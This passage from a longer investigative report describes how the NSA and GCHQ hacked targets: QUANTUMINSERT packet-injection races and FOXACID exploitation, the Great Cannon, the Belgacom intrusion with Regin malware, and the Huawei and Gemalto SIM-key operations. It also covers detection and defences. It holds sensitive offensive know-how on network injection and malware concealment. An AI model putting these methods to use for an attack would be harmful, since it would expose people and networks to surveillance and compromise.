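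Fox-IT traces the idea to the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who used it in 1994, long before the NSA adopted it. Mitnick had to predict the sequence numbers because he could not see them, while the NSA could see them on a great many links at once.

### Why distance decides who wins

NSA's *Getting Close to the Forward-based Defense with QFIRE* (2011), a set of slides, includes timings that the agency measured in October 2010. They show the minimum delay at each stage between spotting a request and answering it:

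| Stage | Delay (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor recognizes the target | 10 | 10 |
| A message network carries the alert | 120 | 130 |
| TURBINE decides on a response | 20 | 150 |
| A one-way link passes the order out of the classified network | 20 | 170 |
| A covert network carries it to the shooter | 70 | 240 |
| The shooter sends the forged reply | 75 | 315 |

The slide then gives 686 milliseconds as the total time for reaching the target, with no explanation of the other 371 milliseconds. The actual time probably varied a lot, and 315 milliseconds was the best case.

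Suppose a packet takes 75 milliseconds to travel between a browser and a web server, and the server needs 50 to prepare the page. The genuine reply then arrives after 75 + 50 + 75 = 200 milliseconds. Suppose also that the sensor is 10 milliseconds from the target. With the NSA's system of 2010, the forged reply arrives after 10 + 315 = 325 milliseconds at the earliest, which is at least 125 too late. If the control system and the shooter are instead in the same building as the sensor, the two long journeys across the NSA's networks are eliminated. Recognition, decision and the one-way link take 50 milliseconds, and travel to and from the target adds 20, so the forged reply arrives after about 70. Even if the shooter needs some time of its own, the forged reply still arrives well before the genuine one.

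Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so even a server on the far side of the Earth could in theory answer in little more than 200 milliseconds. A system that needed at least 315 milliseconds therefore depended on slow servers, roundabout routes or satellite links. The slides include the line "For many links/targets: too slow to win the race!" Alerts from overseas sites had to cross an ocean to NSA headquarters before the system could respond. QFIRE was a pilot project to put all the parts at the collection site, but it was still under development according to the slides, which do not establish how widely the agency deployed it.

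The agency could also gain time by acting before the browser requested a page. The browser and server first exchange short greetings, and the shooter could fire as soon as the sensor detected the server's greeting. This saved the time of a full round trip between sensor and target, which helped most when the two were far apart. But, as Fox-IT notes, the browser has not yet sent its cookie at that point, so the attacker cannot use it to check who the person is. An attacker who already knows the target's internet address doesn't need the cookie, which may be one reason that fixed addresses were among QUANTUM's easiest targets.

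The attacker needs two things that most hackers lack: a view of the target's traffic and a machine close enough to answer first. *How the NSA Attacks Tor/Firefox Users With QUANTUM and FOXACID* (Schneier, 2013) attributes the NSA's position on the internet backbone to its secret partnerships with American telecommunications companies, and says the attack would be hard for anybody else to carry out reliably. Weaver stressed how little a smaller attack needs. *Nicholas Weaver Explains how QUANTUM Works* (Schneier, 2014) quotes him as saying that a $50 Raspberry Pi in a Washington Starbucks could do the same to customers on its Wi-Fi. I think both are right, because the software is simple and the hard part is getting into a position to see the targets' traffic.

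### What FOXACID does with the browser

The NSA slide deck *Tailored Access Operations* illustrates the attack with a target who logs into Yahoo. The forged packet reaches the computer before Yahoo's. The Yahoo page still loads, so the target sees nothing odd, but in the background the browser also opens an address on a FOXACID server.

FOXACID servers had ordinary-looking domain names that nobody could trace to the NSA. Anyone could visit the home page without being attacked. An attack began only if the browser requested a special address, called a tag. TAO created each tag for one operation and one target, so the server could identify the target from the tag.

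The server then had to choose an exploit. According to Schneier, TAO kept a library of them and weighed the target's value, the target's technical skill and the exploit's value. It saved the best exploits for the most important targets. Against technically skilled people who might notice the attack, it used less valuable ones, because a defender who catches a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, whose fix makes it useless against updated computers. These rules conflict for an engineer at a large technology company, who is both a valuable target and more likely than most people to notice an attack.

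Software makers also disable exploits by accident. One of TAO's tools attacked users of Tor, an anonymity network, through a flaw in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed the faulty component without knowing that the NSA was exploiting it. Agency staff were confident they would find a replacement exploit, and FOXACID's modular design let them swap one in without changing the rest of the system.

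If the browser had a usable flaw and the computer's security software looked unlikely to raise an alarm, FOXACID installed a small first implant. One such implant, VALIDATOR, ran on Windows versions from 98 to Server 2003. It contacted an NSA server, collected basic information about the machine, and could fetch files or delete itself. Analysts used it to confirm the target's identity and location under the NSA's rules on protecting Americans before an operator installed a more capable implant. This limited how often the NSA's better tools ended up on the wrong computer, although the agency had already hacked the computer by the time it confirmed whose it was.

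TAO also sent people to FOXACID without QUANTUM, through phishing emails. By 2008, infected computers were sending back so much data that the NSA had to build a separate system to manage it.

### The variants and their success rates

Most of the variants are the same race with a different forged message. NSA's *There is More Than One Way to QUANTUM*, a one-page table, gives their starting dates and results:

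| Variant | Start | What it did | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUANTUMSKY | 2004 | Broke connections to block a web page | Successful |
| QUANTUMINSERT | 2005 | Redirected a browser to FOXACID | Highly successful |
| QUANTUMBOT | 2007 | Took over computers that criminals had already hijacked | Over 140,000 taken over |
| QUANTUMBISCUIT | 2007 | Reached people behind large proxies, who lack a predictable address | Limited success from NSA headquarters |
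| QUANTUMDNS | 2008 | Forged the answer when a computer looked up a website's address | Successful |
| QUANTUMCOPPER | 2008 | Corrupted files during upload or download | Tested only |
| QUANTUMHAND | 2010 | Infected the computers of Facebook users | Successful |
| QUANTUMSMACKDOWN | 2010 | Blocked malware on its way to US military computers | Tested only |

According to the table, TAO used QUANTUMINSERT to place 300 implants in 2010. That is a small number compared with the millions of records that the NSA took from cables every day, but TAO could not exploit these targets by any other means.

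The success rates for particular websites are patchier. The NSA's slides list Yahoo, Facebook and fixed internet addresses as the targets with the "greatest success", but give no percentages. The agency's list of targets also included LinkedIn and Twitter, and analysts with an agreement in place could use GCHQ's version to reach Gmail users as well. IBTimes UK's *GCHQ Targeted Telecoms Staff Through Fake LinkedIn Website* quotes a 2012 document in which the success rate for LinkedIn, the site GCHQ imitated to reach Belgacom's engineers, "is looking to be greater than 50%". Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Maintains Its Own Catalog of Advanced Hacking Tools* quotes an NSA presentation in which some QUANTUM missions succeed up to 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for spam. Another "80%" in the files is the share of GCHQ's hacking accesses that used the QUANTUMBISCUIT technique,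 not a success rate.

These are the agencies' own figures, and it is not clear whether they are success rates per attempt or per mission. The two can differ greatly. An attacker who wins only one race in ten, but gets 20 independent chances as the target browses, has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of winning at least once. The success rate per mission can therefore be high even if the attacker loses most races. Repetition does not help on a link that is always too slow, and an attacker who wins the race still needs a flaw in the target's browser.

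### How a defender can detect it

A man-on-the-side attacker cannot remove the genuine reply, so it arrives too. A defender who records the traffic will find two packets with the same sequence number but different contents. A server may legitimately send a packet twice, but *Detecting QUANTUMINSERT* (Schneier, 2015) notes that the two copies then have the same general content. The evidence remains even if the forgery arrives too late and the browser ignores it, so repeated attempts leave more of it.

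Fox-IT built a small version of the attack to study this. One virtual machine watched a browser's traffic, and another sent the browser forged replies. A second clue was the packets' "time to live", a counter that each router on the way reduces by one. A shooter is usually closer to the target than the real server, so its packets tend to arrive with a higher count. The attacker can change the starting value but would have trouble matching the real server's exactly.

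Fox-IT released detection code for three widely used intrusion detection programs. Fox-IT took the idea for the duplicate-packet test partly from a leaked slide in which Canada's CSEC, one of the agencies' partners, described it.

The test works only if somebody is inspecting the traffic between the browser and the internet, which a company may do at its office but rarely does at an engineer's home. An attacker can also forge a packet that closes the connection, after which many detection programs stop monitoring it and never compare the genuine reply with the forged one. Alarms often have innocent causes. In August 2015 Fox-IT reported on injections it had found in real traffic, and its examples were network appliances blocking content such as advertisements, and some Chinese websites.

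### Encryption and the openings that remain

HTTPS encrypts and authenticates everything a browser and a website's server send each other. In the usual attack, this prevents the sensor from reading the cookie that identifies the target and the shooter from producing a reply that the browser will accept. In an essay reposted as *We already knew that the NSA has weaponized the internet* (2014), Weaver judged that Facebook's switch to encryption "should thwart" the attack on its users.

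HTTPS has spread to most of the web since 2013, so QUANTUMINSERT in its original form must have far fewer chances today. Several gaps remained in 2015, and some of them still matter:

- A browser may make its first request to a site without encryption and wait for the site to redirect it. A setting named HSTS closes this gap by telling the browser to use only HTTPS in future.
- An encrypted site may load an advertisement or script over an unencrypted connection, and an attacker needs only one such request. Fox-IT therefore advised website owners to encrypt every resource on a page.
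- Companies often left traffic inside their own networks unencrypted. An intruder who already has a foothold there can run the same race against a colleague's browser, with very short distances.
- HTTPS does not hide or protect the outer layer of a connection, so an attacker can still break the connection as QUANTUMSKY did.

A website proves its identity with a digital certificate. An attacker with a forged certificate could impersonate even an encrypted site, but the forgery would have to come from an authority that browsers trust, and browsers would probably stop trusting that authority if it were discovered. Phishing is easier and leads the target to the same FOXACID server.

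### The Great Cannon

In March 2015 someone used a similar system to attack GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship, and two pages the group ran on GitHub, a site owned by an American code-hosting company. When people outside China visited websites with scripts or advertisements from the Chinese company Baidu, the system sometimes sent them a malicious script instead, which made their browsers flood the targets with requests. *China's Great Cannon* (2015), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and its collaborators, named the system and analyzed how it worked.

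*An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"* describes a test in which researchers sent 30,000 requests to a Baidu server from three addresses. The Cannon answered 526 of them, or 1.75 percent, and no genuine reply ever followed a forged one. When the researchers sent the same request again with the same sequence numbers, Baidu's server answered it as a new request, so the Cannon must have dropped the first copy. This makes the Cannon a man in the middle, unlike QUANTUM, and Fox-IT's duplicate-packet test would not detect it. The paper observes that QUANTUM is closer in design to the Great Firewall, China's censorship system, which also injects packets without removing the genuine ones.

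Strong evidence suggests that the Chinese government was responsible. The Cannon sat beside the Great Firewall on the links of two internet providers, and packets from both systems had the same odd pattern in their time-to-live counter, which the researchers had not seen in any public software. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson deflected questions about the attack and stressed that China is itself often a victim of hacking.

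Nobody has shown that the Cannon infected a chosen person's computer. Citizen Lab judged that this would take only a simple configuration change, to select traffic from one person's address instead of traffic to Baidu's. Other governments could buy similar tools, which the surveillance companies FinFisher and Hacking Team offered in their product literature. *The Further Democratization of QUANTUM* (Schneier, 2015) reported that by April 2015 a professor at Stony Brook University had assigned his students to build a rudimentary version as homework.

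## The GCHQ intrusion into Belgacom and the Regin malware

GCHQ found the accounts of three Belgacom engineers among its intercepted cookies. Belgacom was Belgium's largest telecommunications company and was majority-owned by the Belgian state. In what it called Operation Socialist, GCHQ infected engineers' computers at Belgacom, reached the company's core network and remained undetected for about two years. The case is unusually well documented because GCHQ's progress reports leaked and investigators also found the malware.

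### Why a roaming hub was worth attacking

When people use their phones abroad, the foreign operator exchanges data with their home operator through a roaming hub, known as a GRX. Belgacom's subsidiary BICS ran one of the largest. Der Spiegel's *GCHQ Used Fake LinkedIn Pages to Target Engineers* (2013) quotes Philippe Langlois, a mobile network specialist, as saying that the world has several hundred mobile operators but only about two dozen GRX providers. An agency inside one hub could therefore reach the customers of many operators.

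GCHQ's slide deck *Mobile Networks in World* gives the "ultimate goal" as access to Belgacom's core GRX routers, from which GCHQ could carry out man-in-the-middle attacks on targets roaming with smartphones. Unlike QUANTUM, these attacks would not depend on a forged reply reaching the target before the real one. Langlois thought control of the routers would let an agency read everything the target did online, track the phone or put spyware on it.

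GCHQ also wanted to get around encryption. Belgacom exchanged data with many operators through virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt data in transit. From inside Belgacom, GCHQ could hope to take the data before it was encrypted. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* suggests that GCHQ may also have wanted to spy on NATO and the European Union's institutions, which were Belgacom customers. That is plausible, but neither appears in the text of GCHQ's slides.

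GCHQ's network analysts had made too little progress on mobile networks, so the agency set up three short, intensive projects, including Operation Socialist. The operation's team brought together network analysts from Cheltenham, Bude and Cyprus; hackers from two sites; a data miner; a VPN expert; and a specialist in public sources. The team had priority access to GCHQ's hackers, tool developers and legal staff.

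A sister project, Wylekey, targeted the clearing houses that settle roaming bills between operators. At one of them, Mach, GCHQ prepared "targeting packs" for six employees. GCHQ charted the work and private computers, Skype name and Gmail account of one target, a computer expert at the Indian branch.

### From the engineers' computers to the core network

After the team identified the engineers, it worked out which of the cables accessible to GCHQ carried their traffic. Some of the staff used LinkedIn, so GCHQ adapted its packet-injection attack to that site. When a targeted engineer opened LinkedIn, his browser received a normal-looking copy of the page that infected his computer. Belgacom's staff reached the web through a shared proxy, so many of them appeared to have the same address. GCHQ therefore added a "white listing" function, presumably to limit the attack to the people it had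 chosen.

According to the slides, GCHQ had access to six machines in the address range of the engineers and support staff, and to two more in the outer zone of the network, where a company puts the servers that outsiders can reach. The documents name only three engineers as targets, so GCHQ infected either other people's computers as well or several computers per engineer.

GCHQ's review for January to March 2011 records that the operation had gained access "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". The Intercept's articles differ on whether the first infections occurred in 2010 or early 2011, but the review shows they had succeeded by the end of March 2011.

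GCHQ still had to get from the engineers' computers to the routers. Its analysts spent the next months mapping the internal network and advising the hackers which machines to take over. In GCHQ's review for July to September, attacks on roaming phones were still the "end goal". According to the slides, the hackers were "getting close" to the core routers and were already on computers with access to them.

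By December 2011, GCHQ had begun a second push, Operation Socialist II, this time with its codebreakers. According to GCHQ's review for that quarter, the team identified the mobile operators that connected to Belgacom by VPN and determined which tunnels carried the protocol used for roaming phones' data. It then helped process that data so analysts could extract selectors from it. The Intercept concluded from the documents that GCHQ had broken into these links.

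### Discovery and removal

In the summer of 2012, BICS employees complained that emails were not arriving. Belgacom's technicians could not find the cause. In June 2013, after a Windows update, the fault returned, worse than before, and Microsoft could not explain it either. Belgacom's security team began to suspect malware and hired Fox-IT, which found files disguised as Microsoft software on the mail server. People familiar with the investigation told The Intercept that without the email fault, the malware would probably have stayed for several more years.

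On 21 June 2013 a Belgacom administrator uploaded one of the files to VirusTotal, a public website that checks files with many antivirus programs. The Intercept later found the file and identified it as a loader for Regin, an espionage program that security firms had been detecting under that name since March 2011. Microsoft had added Regin to its malware encyclopedia in the month when GCHQ was completing its first successful quarter inside Belgacom. Antivirus programs could still miss Regin because they recognize known code, and its developers made each loader look different by mixing in pieces of unrelated programs.

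The investigators found malware on more than 120 of Belgacom's systems, up to 70 of them personal computers. They also found that someone had compromised the large Cisco routers at the core of the company's international network. Belgacom then ordered that only Cisco employees could handle the routers, which one investigator complained ruled out an independent inspection. Soon afterwards, Belgacom told Fox-IT to stop investigating and write its report. A nondisclosure agreement prevented Fox-IT from warning other companies. It is still not publicly known how GCHQ got into the routers.

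On 30 August 2013 the malware began deleting itself from Belgacom's computers, and much of it was gone within minutes, but the investigators had already made copies. GCHQ had evidently learned of the discovery, though nobody has established how. It may have read about the investigation in Belgacom's email, since its malware was on the mail servers, or noticed the malware file on VirusTotal.

Belgacom's staff, the police and military intelligence started the main clean-up on 14 September. The first press reports appeared two days later, and on 20 September Der Spiegel published the documents that named GCHQ. Belgacom eventually replaced thousands of computers, at a cost of several million euros.

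### Was customer data safe?

Belgacom said in a press release on 16 September that there was "no indication of any impact on the customers or their data". Its executives later told a committee of the European Parliament that private communications had not been compromised and that the clean-up had been "meticulous".

GCHQ's reviews are hard to reconcile with this, because they describe work on the links that carried other operators' data, which was customer data. VRT NWS's *Britain's GCHQ hacked Belgacom's computers* reported that the documents showed GCHQ intercepting the communications of NATO and the EU. The reviews support the more cautious conclusion that GCHQ had access to customers' traffic and was processing some of it, but they do not establish whose messages, if any, GCHQ read.

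Belgacom may honestly have found no sign of stolen customer data, but that was no reason to reassure customers, because the malware hid what it took. It packed the data it collected into compressed files with several layers of encryption and sent them out during business hours, when they blended in with normal traffic. The Belgian investigators could not fully decrypt these files, so they never found out exactly what GCHQ had taken.

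An anonymous source familiar with the investigation told The Intercept that the clean-up was only partial and that he believed the malware was still there. No published technical evidence supports this opinion. Belgacom could have answered it much more convincingly by letting outsiders examine the routers.

### How Regin worked

Symantec's *Regin* (2015) and Kaspersky's *The Regin Platform* (2014) describe a general framework for spying rather than a single program. Symantec divided it into six stages, and each of the early stages finds, decrypts and starts the next:

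| Stage | Function | Where it was stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Installs Regin | Never recovered; perhaps only in memory |
| 1 | Loads stage 2 | An ordinary file that looks like a Windows driver |
| 2 | Loads stage 3 and can hide stage 1 | Encrypted, in places where Windows keeps settings or extra information about folders |
| 3 | Provides encryption, compression and networking | Encrypted, in the same kinds of places |
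| 4 | Loads further modules | An encrypted container that works like a small disk of its own |
| 5 | Does the actual spying | More encrypted containers |

The only program visible on the disk was the stage 1 loader, which did nothing suspicious except start the next stage. Newer versions for 64-bit Windows stored that next stage beyond the end of the last disk partition, in an area ordinary programs do not read. Regin could also remove its loading stages and leave only the encrypted containers, which fits what the investigators saw on 30 August.

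The operators chose modules for each victim. Some modules recorded keystrokes, took screenshots, stole passwords or recovered deleted files, and another extracted mail from Microsoft Exchange servers like the one that malfunctioned at Belgacom. Even compression and encryption were separate modules, so the operators could replace one without changing the others. The modular design also made analysis harder, because an investigator with a few recovered files could not tell what the rest of the system did.

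Computers infected with Regin passed messages to one another, so a machine deep inside a network never had to contact the attackers directly. In one Middle Eastern country, Kaspersky found linked infected computers at the president's office, a bank, a research center and an educational network. Commands could reach the president's office through the bank, and the traffic would look to the office's administrators like ordinary contact with a local institution. Kaspersky counted 27 victim organizations in 14 countries. Regin's best-known individual victim was the Belgian cryptographer Jean-Jacques Quisquater.

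One Regin module collected the commands that engineers send to base station controllers, the machines that manage groups of mobile phone antennas. Kaspersky recovered a log from a large operator, covering about a month in April and May 2008, with commands for 136 cells and the usernames and passwords of engineering accounts. SecurityWeek placed this operator in the Middle East, so the log does not come from Belgacom. Some of the commands switched cells on or off, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kaspersky believed the log mixed commands from real administrators with commands from Regin's operators. The attackers could therefore have manipulated the network, but it is unclear from the log how far they did so.

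Most of this analysis concerns 32-bit versions of Regin. The file from Belgacom was a 64-bit loader, and Symantec recovered none of the spying modules for 64-bit systems. The published research therefore explains Regin's methods of hiding much better than its activity inside Belgacom.

### How strong the attribution is

GCHQ was almost certainly responsible for the intrusion. Its internal reviews name Belgacom and describe the work quarter by quarter, and their account matches what the investigators found. Neither GCHQ nor the British government has acknowledged responsibility.

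The link between GCHQ and Regin rests on separate evidence, some of it much better than the rest:

- The file uploaded on 21 June 2013 came in an archive with system logs that identify a Belgacom computer, and sources close to the investigation confirmed that Regin was the malware on the company's systems.
- In January 2015 Der Spiegel published the code of a keystroke logger named QWERTY with a set of Snowden's documents. Kaspersky's *Comparing the Regin module 50251 and the "Qwerty" keylogger* showed that it shares source code with a Regin module and depends on another Regin module to work. Kaspersky concluded that the two sets of developers were the same people or were working together. This is probably the strongest technical evidence.
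- Belgian investigators found the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride" in the malware. Snowden's documents use them for a hacking tool shared by GCHQ and the NSA.
- The codenames "Legspin" and "Hopscotch" occur in both Regin and GCHQ's papers. Legspin is a good match, since GCHQ used it to exploit computers and Kaspersky's *An analysis of Regin's Hopscotch and Legspin* describes a tool for controlling a computer remotely, compiled in 2003. Hopscotch is a weaker one. In Regin it runs programs on other machines in a network, while the GCHQ document describes part of a system for analyzing intercepted data, so the shared name could be a coincidence.

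Regin may not have been exclusively British. Kaspersky noted that the matching modules in QWERTY and Regin had different identification numbers, perhaps because different groups used the same platform. Ronald Prins, the director of Fox-IT, was convinced that both British and American agencies used Regin, and industry sources told The Intercept that it was also on the EU systems that the NSA had targeted. The presence of Regin on a computer therefore suggests a Five Eyes operation but does not identify the country responsible. The NSA denied involvement in the Belgacom operation, and whether it helped is unclear.

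### The Belgian inquiry

Belgacom filed a criminal complaint in July 2013. The resulting inquiry, code-named Trinity, included the federal police, the domestic secret service and military intelligence.

The police traced the stolen data to rented servers in India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Romania. The rental companies handed over their customers' details, but the people named did not exist. Their supposed addresses were in Germany and Denmark, and the German one was a theater. Some of the payments led to Britain, but they had been made with prepaid cards obtained anonymously in Kent and elsewhere.

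Snowden's documents identified GCHQ as the intruder, but the Belgian police had them only from the press, partly redacted, and did not regard them as direct evidence. Investigators discussed asking Snowden to authenticate them, but a senior prosecutor, Frederic Van Leeuw, rejected the idea because it might anger the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to assist, saying it would not investigate a member state. When The Intercept asked which rule prevented it, a Europol spokesman cited a policy that had come into force in 2017, more than three years after the Belgian request.

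Britain did not publicly admit to the intrusion. GCHQ declined to answer The Intercept's questions and repeated that its work was "authorised, necessary and proportionate". British and Belgian officials met several times after the intrusion became public, but the Belgian investigators were not told whether the two governments were discussing the intrusion. In January 2016 Alexander De Croo, Belgium's telecoms minister, speculated that his country's own intelligence services might have agreed to the operation. He offered no evidence and said he did not have access to everything.

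By February 2018 the police file ran to thousands of pages and was about to go to the prosecutor, Geert Schoorens. The Intercept's sources expected him to send a report to parliament and close the case without charges, compensation or sanctions. They had never thought Britain was likely to hand over its spies.

Belgacom, by then renamed Proximus, committed more than $55 million to improving its security. It set up a cyberdefense unit, hired hackers to test its networks, and began constantly monitoring internal traffic. It also reduced the number of computers with access to the sensitive parts of the network, which would have made it harder for an attacker to get from an engineer's browser to the core routers.

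### Regin at Yandex

Regin appeared again at Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Reuters reported on 27 June 2019 that hackers working for Western intelligence had broken into Yandex's research and development unit in October and November 2018. The report, carried by The Moscow Times as *Western Intelligence Hacked 'Russia's Google' Yandex to Spy on Accounts* (2019), cited four people with knowledge of the matter, three of whom knew of the intrusion directly.

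The hackers targeted a group of developers and seemed to be looking for technical information about how Yandex authenticates users, which could help an agency impersonate a user and read private messages. According to the sources, the purpose was espionage, not disruption or the theft of intellectual property. But the same method would work equally well for stealing intellectual property, since it required access to the developers' knowledge of their own system.

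Yandex confirmed an attack but did not say who was responsible. A spokesman said that its security team had detected it "at a very early stage" and neutralized it before it did any damage. In a longer statement quoted in CERT-EU's *Russian digital services provider targeted by Western intelligence agencies* (2019), he added that no user data had been compromised. Reuters' sources said the hackers had kept their access for at least several weeks before anyone noticed. Both accounts could be true if the hackers had spent those weeks looking around, though that would have given them plenty of time to read technical documents.

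The attribution of the Yandex hack is weaker than in the Belgacom case because no leaked document describes the operation. It depends on the anonymous sources and on a private assessment by Kaspersky, which Yandex had called in and which publicly declined to comment. A false flag was possible because The Intercept had put samples of Regin online in 2014, but some of the Regin code at Yandex had not appeared in any known earlier attack, so the hackers could not have used only the public samples. Symantec also told Reuters that it had recently found a new version of Regin, though it would not say where. Reuters could not determine which of the Five Eyes countries was responsible.

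## Breaking into equipment makers: Huawei and Gemalto

The hackers who broke into Yandex wanted to know how one company's system worked. Such knowledge is more useful when the company sells its system to others, because what an agency learns from a supplier can help it target every network that uses the supplier's products.

The NSA targeted designs at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, and GCHQ targeted secret keys at Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Equipment makers sell the same design to many customers, so if an agency finds a flaw in a router's source code, every network running that version has it too. The maker's files also show who its customers are, and its training manuals explain how engineers set the equipment up. The agency still has to reach each router and exploit the flaw, so a break-in at the maker only makes later attacks easier. A break-in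 at a supplier that creates its customers' secret keys is more dangerous, because the agency can use a stolen key without exploiting a flaw.

### Shotgiant

The NSA called its operation against Huawei Shotgiant. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) says it began in early 2009. The New York Times, which reported the story the same day, said 2007, according to MyJoyOnline's *Leaked Snowden documents show NSA hacked Chinese telecom company*. The NSA began reading Huawei's mail in January 2009, so the two dates could both be right if it spent the first two years preparing.

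According to two slides from a 2010 NSA presentation, the agency wanted to determine whether Huawei was gathering signals intelligence for the Chinese government. It also wanted to use Huawei's presence in other countries to get into "networks of interest", because "many of our targets communicate over Huawei produced products". The priority countries included Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba, so many of the people the NSA hoped to reach were not Chinese, and their only connection with Huawei was that their phone company had bought its equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant* cites a New York Times report that the NSA also planned to use the access for offensive cyber operations if the president ordered them.

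The list also included documenting the Shotgiant process for later use against other "non-partnerable" companies, presumably ones that would not cooperate with the NSA. The slides don't name these companies.

The operation succeeded in getting into Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA copied:

- the company's email archive, including messages from the chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang;
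- a list of 1,400 customers;
- internal documents for training engineers on Huawei's products;
- the source code of individual products.

Huawei sent all its employees' email through one office in Shenzhen. The NSA had access to that part of the network, so it could read a large share of the email of a company with 150,000 employees without breaking into their computers one by one. The agency wrote in an internal document that it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it". It later had the same problem with the Yahoo mailboxes.

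An expert quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* expected the NSA to search Huawei's source code for backdoors the company had put there and for zero-days the agency could use itself.

### What the documents leave open

The published Shotgiant documents do not show whether the NSA ever used the source code to get into a customer's network. The agency had implants for Huawei firewalls and routers, which appear in the ANT catalog of about 2008. If Shotgiant began in 2009, the NSA developed those implants without it. If it began in 2007, the implants might have come from its early stages, but nothing published connects the two.

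It is also unclear what the NSA learned about any ties between Huawei and the Chinese military. Der Spiegel noted that the documents do not show whether the agency found what it was looking for. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2019 survey of supply-chain spying, found no evidence of such ties in the 2014 reporting.

A separate NSA briefing, which The Intercept published as *PRC Information Warfare & Huawei* (2019), is more definite. It lists Huawei's "affiliations" with the People's Liberation Army and two security ministries, but gives no evidence and doesn't define the word, which could mean anything from selling them telephones to following their orders. Its newest figures are from 2009, so it probably doesn't report Shotgiant's results, and the 2010 slides still present spying by Huawei as an open question.

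The briefing explains why the agency was worried. In 2008 Mitsubishi won a contract to upgrade TAT-14, a transatlantic cable that carried defense industry communications. It subcontracted the work to Huawei, which installed one of its high-end routers. This gave Huawei an opportunity to spy, but the briefing does not claim that it did.

Huawei's spokesman, Bill Plummer, argued that if the NSA had read the company's mail, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so publicly. The agency's silence is weak evidence either way, because it has little reason to clear a foreign company if it finds nothing, and may keep any proof secret to protect its source. Schneier (2014), in *NSA Hacks Huawei*, thought that China was "almost certainly" targeting foreign networks through Huawei's equipment.

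On 20 September 2023, China's Ministry of State Security said that TAO had begun breaking into servers at Huawei's headquarters in 2009 and had monitored them continuously, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). The year, target and agency match what Der Spiegel had published nine years earlier. Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral, noted that the ministry gave no details of attacks after 2009. The ministry also had a political reason to speak then, because Washington was alarmed by a new Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. The statement confirms that the Chinese government accepts the story, but it adds almost no evidence. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin accused the NSA of further attacks on targets including Huawei (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, Reuters).

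### Collecting SIM card keys from email

Gemalto made some 2 billion SIM cards a year for about 450 network operators, including all the leading American ones. Each card contains a secret key, called a Ki, and the operator holds a copy. When a phone connects, the network checks that the two copies match. The phone and the network then encrypt their communications, which an eavesdropper needs the key to read.

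Most operators get these keys from a company such as Gemalto, which sells them cards in bulk, writes a key onto each card and sends them a file with all the keys in the batch. In 2011, a single shipment from Gemalto's plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom contained 450,000 cards. On 19 February, The Intercept (2015) revealed from Snowden's documents that GCHQ had worked out how to collect the files in transit. Many suppliers sent them by email or ordinary file transfer with weak encryption, and a few used no encryption.

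GCHQ, with NSA support, found the files by reading the mail of people who handled them. It searched intercepted messages through XKEYSCORE, an NSA search system, scored more than 150 email addresses by how often their owners used certain technical terms, and gave more attention to those with the highest scores. Finding the right few employees evidently mattered far more than reading a lot of mail. In one two-week trial, GCHQ went through the mail of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys, about 60 per person. In another, it obtained 85,000 keys from only six addresses, about 14,000 per address.

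The highest-scoring address belonged to a Huawei employee. Huawei staff addresses were also the largest group GCHQ harvested in the trial, and private Gmail addresses were the third largest.

The documents cover only three months of 2010, in which GCHQ collected millions of keys, according to The Intercept. The keys came from countries including Iran, India and Iceland. By June GCHQ also had 300,000 keys from Somalia. It had no interest in the operators there but thought the NSA might. According to a 2009 NSA document, the agency could process 12 to 22 million keys a second, a figure that measures computing speed rather than the number of keys stolen.

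A key let the agencies return to passive interception. They could record phone traffic from the air, for example with antennas on an embassy roof, and decrypt it without the operator's help or leaving a trace on its network. They could also decrypt calls they had recorded before they had the key, because the phone networks of the time did not use forward secrecy, in which the two sides regularly create new keys and delete the old ones.

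The technique failed against Pakistani operators, who were a priority. GCHQ suggested that the operators might now be using "more secure methods" to transfer their keys. Gemalto later confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani operators at that time. Strong encryption of the files was probably enough to defeat this part of the operation, at least until the agencies found a way into the computers at either end.

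In one slide, GCHQ said it had planted malware on several Gemalto machines and wrote, "believe we have their entire network". In 2011, the agency's HIGHLAND FLING operation targeted the email accounts of Gemalto staff in France and Poland to reach the data stores at the French headquarters and the centers where Gemalto writes keys onto cards. GCHQ was also preparing similar operations against a German competitor, Giesecke & Devrient.

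### Gemalto's inquiry

Gemalto knew nothing of the operation until The Intercept contacted it, and its security team at first found no trace of a break-in. On 25 February, six days after the article, the company reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened" (Gemalto, 2015). It linked the operation to two sophisticated attacks that it had detected in 2010 without learning who was behind them. In June 2010 someone had tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July someone had exploited a mobile operator's trust in its supplier by sending it emails with malicious attachments that appeared to come from Gemalto.

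But Gemalto said that the attackers had reached only its office networks, which did not hold the keys, and could not have carried out a "massive theft" of keys. It pointed out that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in GCHQ's documents, including the Somali one, and that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table, about 2 percent, came from SIM suppliers. This is strong evidence that most of the keys in the trial did not come from Gemalto. It is much weaker evidence about what GCHQ took later, because the trial ended in March 2010, before the attacks that Gemalto detected. An exchange can also contain one key or hundreds of thousands, so the SIM suppliers' share of the keys could be higher or lower than 2 percent.

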